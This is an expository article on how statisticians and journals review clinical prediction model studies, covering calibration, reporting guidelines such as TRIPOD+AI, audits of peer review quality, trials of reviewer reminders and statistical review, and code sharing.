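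Papers with this fault usually report a C statistic in the abstract but include no calibration plot. Such a plot compares predicted risks with observed ones, and the invented model's two points would both lie well below the diagonal line of perfect agreement. For a newly developed model, the statistics editors may also suggest penalisation. Penalisation methods, such as the lasso, shrink the model's weights so that it is less likely to fit quirks of its training data and then give predictions that are too extreme in new patients. Penalisation alone would not fix the invented model, which overstates everyone's risk and needs recalibrating.

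Some machine learning methods are poorly calibrated because they don't account for patients who drop out of follow-up early. A study described on a BMJ blog compared models that predicted cardiovascular disease over ten years, and most of the machine learning models substantially underestimated the risk for this reason. Counting someone who moved away in year three as healthy for the whole decade makes the disease look rarer than it is.

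The same study found that models with C statistics of about 0.87 and similar calibration across the population predicted widely different risks for the same individuals, especially those at high risk. The choice of model could therefore change whether a patient received treatment. A calibration plot would not reveal these differences because it compares groups of patients, so a statistician would have to ask for each model's individual predictions.

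### Claims that go beyond the data

Authors may claim too much even when their analysis is sound. The statistics editors look for unjustified statements about causes, how widely a result applies and what doctors should do next. Prediction studies are prone to all three. Previous admissions may help to predict readmission, but preventing an admission would not necessarily lower a patient's later risk, because the same illness may cause both admissions. Testing a model at one hospital does not show that it will work at another. Even if the model predicts accurately, a trial is needed to find out whether patients do better when doctors see its predictions.

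Such claims tend to appear in the abstract and the conclusion. *The BMJ* tells authors not to go beyond their data in the abstract's conclusions, since many people read nothing else. When a statistician objects, the authors can supply the evidence or soften the claim, which usually means rewriting a few sentences.

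## Editing Diagnostic and Prognostic Research, and whether reviewers apply the rules

In the opening editorial of *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, *A new community for those involved and interested in diagnosis and prognosis* (2017), Collins, Moons and Cook gave weak regulation as their main reason for founding the journal. Before a company can sell a drug, regulators tell it which kinds of studies to run, in which order, and what to register and report. Tests, prediction models and decision apps were mostly free of such control, and many could go on sale, or into medical guidelines and daily care, without any formal evaluation. Researchers in the field largely regulated themselves, so a doctor deciding whether to trust a model had to rely heavily on the published studies.

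Those studies were often poor. Most researchers did not have to register an observational study in advance, so they could search their data for a striking pattern and leave disappointing results unpublished.

### The journal's rules

Moons and colleagues required authors to follow reporting guidelines, including TRIPOD for prediction models, STARD for diagnostic accuracy, REMARK for tumour markers and GRIPS for genetic risk prediction. They also promised to publish all well-conducted research, whatever its result, so a team that tested the readmission model at a second hospital and found it barely better than chance could publish that finding.

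The journal particularly wanted such tests of existing models, according to the launch announcement from NDORMS, Collins' department at Oxford. In the first issue, a review of models that predict diabetes in early pregnancy found few tests on new patients and no head-to-head comparisons, so doctors could not tell which models were promising.

The editors encouraged authors to publish protocols but did not require it. A protocol sets out the analysis in advance, so readers can see whether the authors later changed it. Moons and colleagues hoped theirs would be the first journal to actively encourage protocols for this kind of research.

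Collins and Moons still described themselves as editors-in-chief of *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* in April 2026. Cook may still be one too, but the latest list that includes her dates from 2024. It is unclear whether the journal's rules now name TRIPOD+AI. In May 2025, the journal's *Aims and scope* named no reporting guideline and referred authors to BioMed Central's general policies. Collins and Moons led the TRIPOD+AI update, so they presumably expect authors to use it.

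On the same page, the journal asks reviewers to judge whether a manuscript is sound and coherent, whether it duplicates published work and whether it is clear enough to publish. The list does not include checking the manuscript against its reporting guideline.

### What reviewers comment on

Collins' group examined how reviewers for BioMed Central (BMC) journals assess prediction models. Ma, MacCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Peer review of prediction model studies in oncology needs improvement*, collected the open reviews of regression-based cancer prediction models that these journals published in 2021. Two investigators independently assessed each review with ARCADIA, a 13-item tool for judging review quality.

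The median review was 243 words long, and the longest was 677. Of the reviews, 82.7% commented on the methods or results and 67.3% on presentation, but only 38.5% evaluated the statistical methods and 19.2% suggested statistical revisions. No reviewer checked that a paper followed a reporting guideline, and only one mentioned a guideline.

Reviews at large general journals are longer. Geldsetzer, Heemann and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals*, found that the median review in 2021 was 508 words at *The BMJ* and 402 at *BMC Medicine*. They counted only first-round reviews, which are probably longer than later ones, so the comparison with the cancer papers is rough. A short review can also be good if the manuscript has few faults.

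The audit covered only papers that passed peer review. If a reviewer found a fatal flaw and persuaded the editor to reject a paper, BMC would not have published the review. Ma and colleagues also could not see the editors' own checks. Staff may have required a completed checklist before sending a manuscript to reviewers, or an editor may have listed missing items in the decision letter. Some reviewers may have checked a paper against TRIPOD, found nothing missing and not mentioned it, though this probably happened rarely, given how much published papers leave out.

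The percentages combine all the BMC journals in the audit, so they do not show how *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* performed. They also predate TRIPOD+AI. The audit is still reasonable evidence that outside reviewers do not routinely enforce reporting guidelines at these journals.

Ma and colleagues call for journals to implement reporting guidelines, make reviewer training mandatory and give reviewers more recognition. Trials of reviewer training, however, give little reason to expect much from it.

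### Trials of ways to improve peer review

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found 22 randomised trials of changes to the review process. Five comparisons, involving 616 reviewers, tested workshops, teaching packages, mentoring or feedback from editors. Training did not clearly improve the reviews, although the results varied a good deal and several trials lost many participants.

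A simpler approach is to remind reviewers what to look for. Speich, Mann and colleagues tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023). The first covered reports of clinical trials at seven journals, including *The BMJ*. For half of the 510 manuscripts, reviewers got an extra email listing ten important CONSORT items that authors often report badly, with instructions to check those items and request anything missing. The second trial did the same at *BMJ Open* for 245 trial protocols, using ten items from SPIRIT. Assessors who did not know which manuscripts' reviewers had been reminded then scored the published articles.

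The table shows these results beside the pooled results from Bruce and colleagues, who expressed effects in standard deviations (SD) because the trials used different scales.

| Change to peer review | Evidence | Outcome | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of ten CONSORT items | 1 trial, 243 published articles | Items adequately reported: 69.3% with reminder, 66.6% without | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
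| Reminder of ten SPIRIT items | 1 trial, 178 published articles | Items adequately reported: 46.1% with reminder, 45.6% without | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Reporting checklist used in review | 2 trials, 152 manuscripts | Quality of final manuscript | 0.19 SD (−0.22 to 0.61) |
| Extra statistical reviewer | 2 trials, 105 manuscripts | Quality of final manuscript | 0.58 SD (0.19 to 0.98) |

The reminders made little or no difference. An improvement of more than about eight percentage points is unlikely, even though the protocols had plenty of room to improve. Reviewers may have missed the email or had no time for another unpaid task, or authors may have ignored their requests for the missing items. Speich and colleagues had not yet analysed the reviewers' comments, so they could not tell which. They did not study prediction models, but there is no obvious reason to expect a reminder about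 TRIPOD+AI to work better. The checklist is long, and many clinical reviewers will not know the methods behind it.

Speich and colleagues recommend that journals hire experts to check reporting, as *Trials* has done. They cite two trials in which persistent checking by an expert made reports much more complete. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes one of them, a small trial at *BMJ Open* in which a researcher who knew CONSORT well evaluated 12 manuscripts while another 12 went through the usual process.

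The other was a 2011 trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. Bruce and colleagues classed it as a trial of checklists, and the inconclusive checklist result in the table comes from combining it with an earlier trial at the same journal. Speich and colleagues counted it as a success for expert checking. Both readings could fit, because a senior statistician did the checking in 2011 and the person applying a checklist may matter more than the checklist does.

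The result for statistical reviewers is the most encouraging for Collins' work at *The BMJ*. If manuscript scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.58 SD means the average manuscript with a statistical reviewer would score higher than about 72% of those without one. However, the same team ran both trials at *Medicina Clínica*, and one randomised 82 manuscripts but analysed only 43. Also, the score measured how clearly and fully authors described their research, not how well they had done it.

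Most journals do not send every paper to a statistician. Hardwicke and Goodman (2020), in *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts*, surveyed 364 leading journals and got usable answers from 107. Of these, 23% arranged statistical review for all their research articles and 34% did so for a tenth or fewer. Among the journals that used it more often, 73% of editors said it led to important changes at least half the time. Journals that value statisticians were probably more likely to reply, so statistical review may be rarer than it was in this sample.

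A statistician's advice also helps only if the journal passes it on and the authors act on it. Hardwicke and Goodman describe an emergency medicine journal that printed many errors its statistical reviewers had flagged. Some authors said they had fixed a problem when they had not, and others ignored the comments. In some cases the journal never passed the comments on. No editor followed up on these cases.

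### What published papers still leave out

No trial seems to have tested whether requiring TRIPOD+AI makes a journal's papers more complete. Evidence on older guidelines is mixed. According to the 2024 study *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*, reports of diagnostic accuracy improved somewhat after STARD appeared, most noticeably in journals that adopted it. But a systematic review of nine guidelines could not establish that journals endorsing them published more complete papers.

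Researchers have since scored many prediction papers against TRIPOD+AI, with widely varying results. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a 2025 review of 28 studies in cancer care, reported average adherence of 60%. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, from 2026, reported 28% across 22 machine learning studies. The covid-19 reviewers also scored 31 studies that used conventional statistics, but against the original TRIPOD, and average adherence was 38%. The gap between the two groups does not prove that machine learning researchers report less, because TRIPOD+AI requires more.

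Totals from different reviews are even harder to compare, since the scorers may have applied different rules. Many of the papers must also have been published before TRIPOD+AI, so their authors could not have followed it. Readers can use the scores to see what is missing from the literature, but not to judge whether the new guideline has changed anything.

A paper can score well on TRIPOD overall and still leave out what another team would need to use or test the model. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a 2026 review, gives a high overall score of 78.7% on the original TRIPOD, but only 17.5% of the studies it covers reported a sample size calculation and 27.5% gave full details of the model. In *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure*, a 2025 review of 50 studies, none reported how the sample size was chosen, and 26 did not say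 whether data were missing or how missing data were handled.

*The BMJ*'s statistics editors often find calibration missing, and studies published elsewhere commonly omit it too. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, extracted a C statistic or its equivalent from 64 studies, but only 38 reported calibration. The reviewers still rated reporting as good in 41 studies.

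Collins and his colleagues also examined the mass production of models from one public dataset, SEER, an American cancer registry that covers almost half the US population. *A critical review of clinical prediction models in oncology* (Tsegaye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found 436 studies published between January and 10 August 2023 that had used SEER to develop a model. Only 13% adhered to a reporting guideline and 3% mentioned a protocol. The 13% probably refers to papers whose authors said they had followed a guideline, so it is not comparable with the average scores above.

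In 94% of the studies, the first author worked in China. Only 3% of those papers named the country where doctors were supposed to use the model, and 22% tested it on Chinese patients. A model built on SEER's American records may give the wrong risks in China, where patients and treatment differ, but 87% of all the papers did not discuss whether SEER was suitable. Tsegaye and colleagues conclude that many of the studies have little scientific value and look like attempts to pad a CV. The omissions are better evidence of low scientific value than of CV padding, since a review of papers cannot establish why people wrote them.

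Volume is also a problem. A wider search found that the number of SEER models rose from 37 in 2016 to more than 700 in 2023.

### Code sharing

TRIPOD+AI encourages authors to share their analysis code, while the original TRIPOD checklist did not mention it. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) therefore compared code sharing in papers that cite each guideline. They collected 3,967 open-access papers that cited one or both by August 2025 and used a large language model to find statements about code. Two people checked the model's output for 500 papers and mostly agreed with it.

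Overall, 12.2% of the papers shared code. Among papers from 2025, the share was 29.7% for those citing TRIPOD+AI (30 of 101) and 11.8% for those citing only the original TRIPOD (42 of 356). Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but authors who know the newer guideline may already be more attentive to open science, or more likely to work in machine learning, where sharing code is common. A paper may also cite a guideline without following it.

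Code sharing varied even more between journals. At *npj Digital Medicine*, where editors can decline a paper if important code is unavailable, 57.1% of 28 papers shared their code. Of the 71 journals with more than ten papers in the review, 17 had none that shared code. This fits the idea that a journal's rules matter more than encouragement in a guideline, though journals with firm rules may also attract more computational work.

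Sharing code does not always make it usable. Sounack and colleagues found 38 links they could not open, often because the repository was private or the address was wrong. Of the 380 working repositories they examined, about 38% specified the other software that the code needs, and 3.9% included tests to check that the code works. A hospital that wanted to rerun the readmission model from a repository that did not specify this software might spend days working out which versions the developers had used.

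### Overlapping roles and editors' own papers

Collins writes, promotes and requires reporting guidelines, and he also studies whether researchers follow them. He is an author of the peer review audit, the SEER review and the code-sharing review. Sounack and colleagues carried out the code-sharing review to prepare for TRIPOD-Code, another guideline that Collins and Moons are helping to develop, and published the guideline's protocol in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* in February 2026. There seems to be no published criticism of this combination of roles.

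In the code-sharing review, Collins and Moons declared their editorial posts and their leadership of TRIPOD. For Diagnostic and Prognostic Research's collection of papers on AI, BioMed Central promises in *Validation and transparency for AI-based diagnosis and prognosis in healthcare* that editors do not handle submissions in which they have a competing interest, and that another member of the editorial board takes over. The replacement may still be a close colleague, since six of the 22 associate editors the journal listed in 2024 also co-wrote TRIPOD+AI.

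Readers can check some of this because Diagnostic and Prognostic Research publishes its peer reviews. The journal's *Peer Review reports* (2025) for a guide by Laura Bonnett, one of those associate editors, list two reviewers' reports and one revision before acceptance, but do not name the editor who accepted the guide.
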